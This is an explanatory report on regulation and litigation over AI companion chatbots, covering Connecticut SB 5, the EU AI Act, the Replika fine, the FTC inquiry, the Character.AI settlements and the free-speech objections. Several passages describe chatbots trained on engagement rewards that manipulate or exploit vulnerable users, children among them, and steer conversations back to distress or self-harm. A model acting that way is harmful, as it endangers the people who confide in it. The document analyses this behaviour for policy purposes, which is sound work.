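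Connecticut's SB 5 directs companies to monitor chatbots for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to MLex's *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes the law's rules on companions as a potential ban on providing chatbots to children. People can sue over violations of the rules on minors and companions, but only the attorney general can enforce most of the rest (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* lists "engagement-optimizing algorithms" among the law's subjects, separately from chatbot safety. The phrase probably refers to the law's provisions on social media feeds.

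The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if the company did not intend it. Training for engagement is not banned as such, but an engagement reward that taught a chatbot to exploit children could therefore be unlawful because of its results. A regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm, which is difficult without logs and training records.

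In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million under European privacy law, partly for lacking effective age checks. The decision concerned personal data and did not address how Replika kept people talking.

### The FTC, settlements and court rulings

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm. The inquiry is a study, so it doesn't accuse the companies of breaking the law or impose rules. But the commission can demand internal documents, which could show whether a company rewarded replies about distress.

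The lawsuits against Character.AI might have produced similar evidence. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, so the public cannot tell whether the settlements required any change to training.

An earlier ruling in Garcia's case is still useful to other plaintiffs. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its chats. An engagement reward looks more like a design choice than an idea, so this distinction could let a plaintiff challenge how a company trained its model. But other courts need not follow a trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could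 review it.

### Free speech and access

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243's original engagement clause as a blanket restriction on speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, so the government must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. The group argued that no one had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify limiting what all adults could experience. That was a fair criticism in 2025, and the evidence that engagement training returns people to harmful topics is still indirect.

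The group also argued that the crisis protocol requirement, which is in the final law, was too vague. It conceded that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but said companies could not know which protocol would satisfy the law.

The industry group TechNet said AB 1064 would threaten students' use of learning tools and "crisis response interventions" (Tech Policy Press). TechNet's members include Meta and OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, but a broad ban could still take chatbots away from a teenager who talks to nobody else. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Some adults will therefore have to give up privacy or accept a more restricted chatbot.

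A narrower law might avoid some of these problems. It could forbid companies to use replies, session length or return visits as a training reward in conversations that mention suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The chatbot could still discuss these subjects and ask whether someone is safe. Companies might argue that choosing a reward is protected expression. A court might also still treat the law as content-based, because it would apply only to certain subjects. The law would miss conversations that the company's software failed to recognise, and auditors would need access to training records to enforce it.
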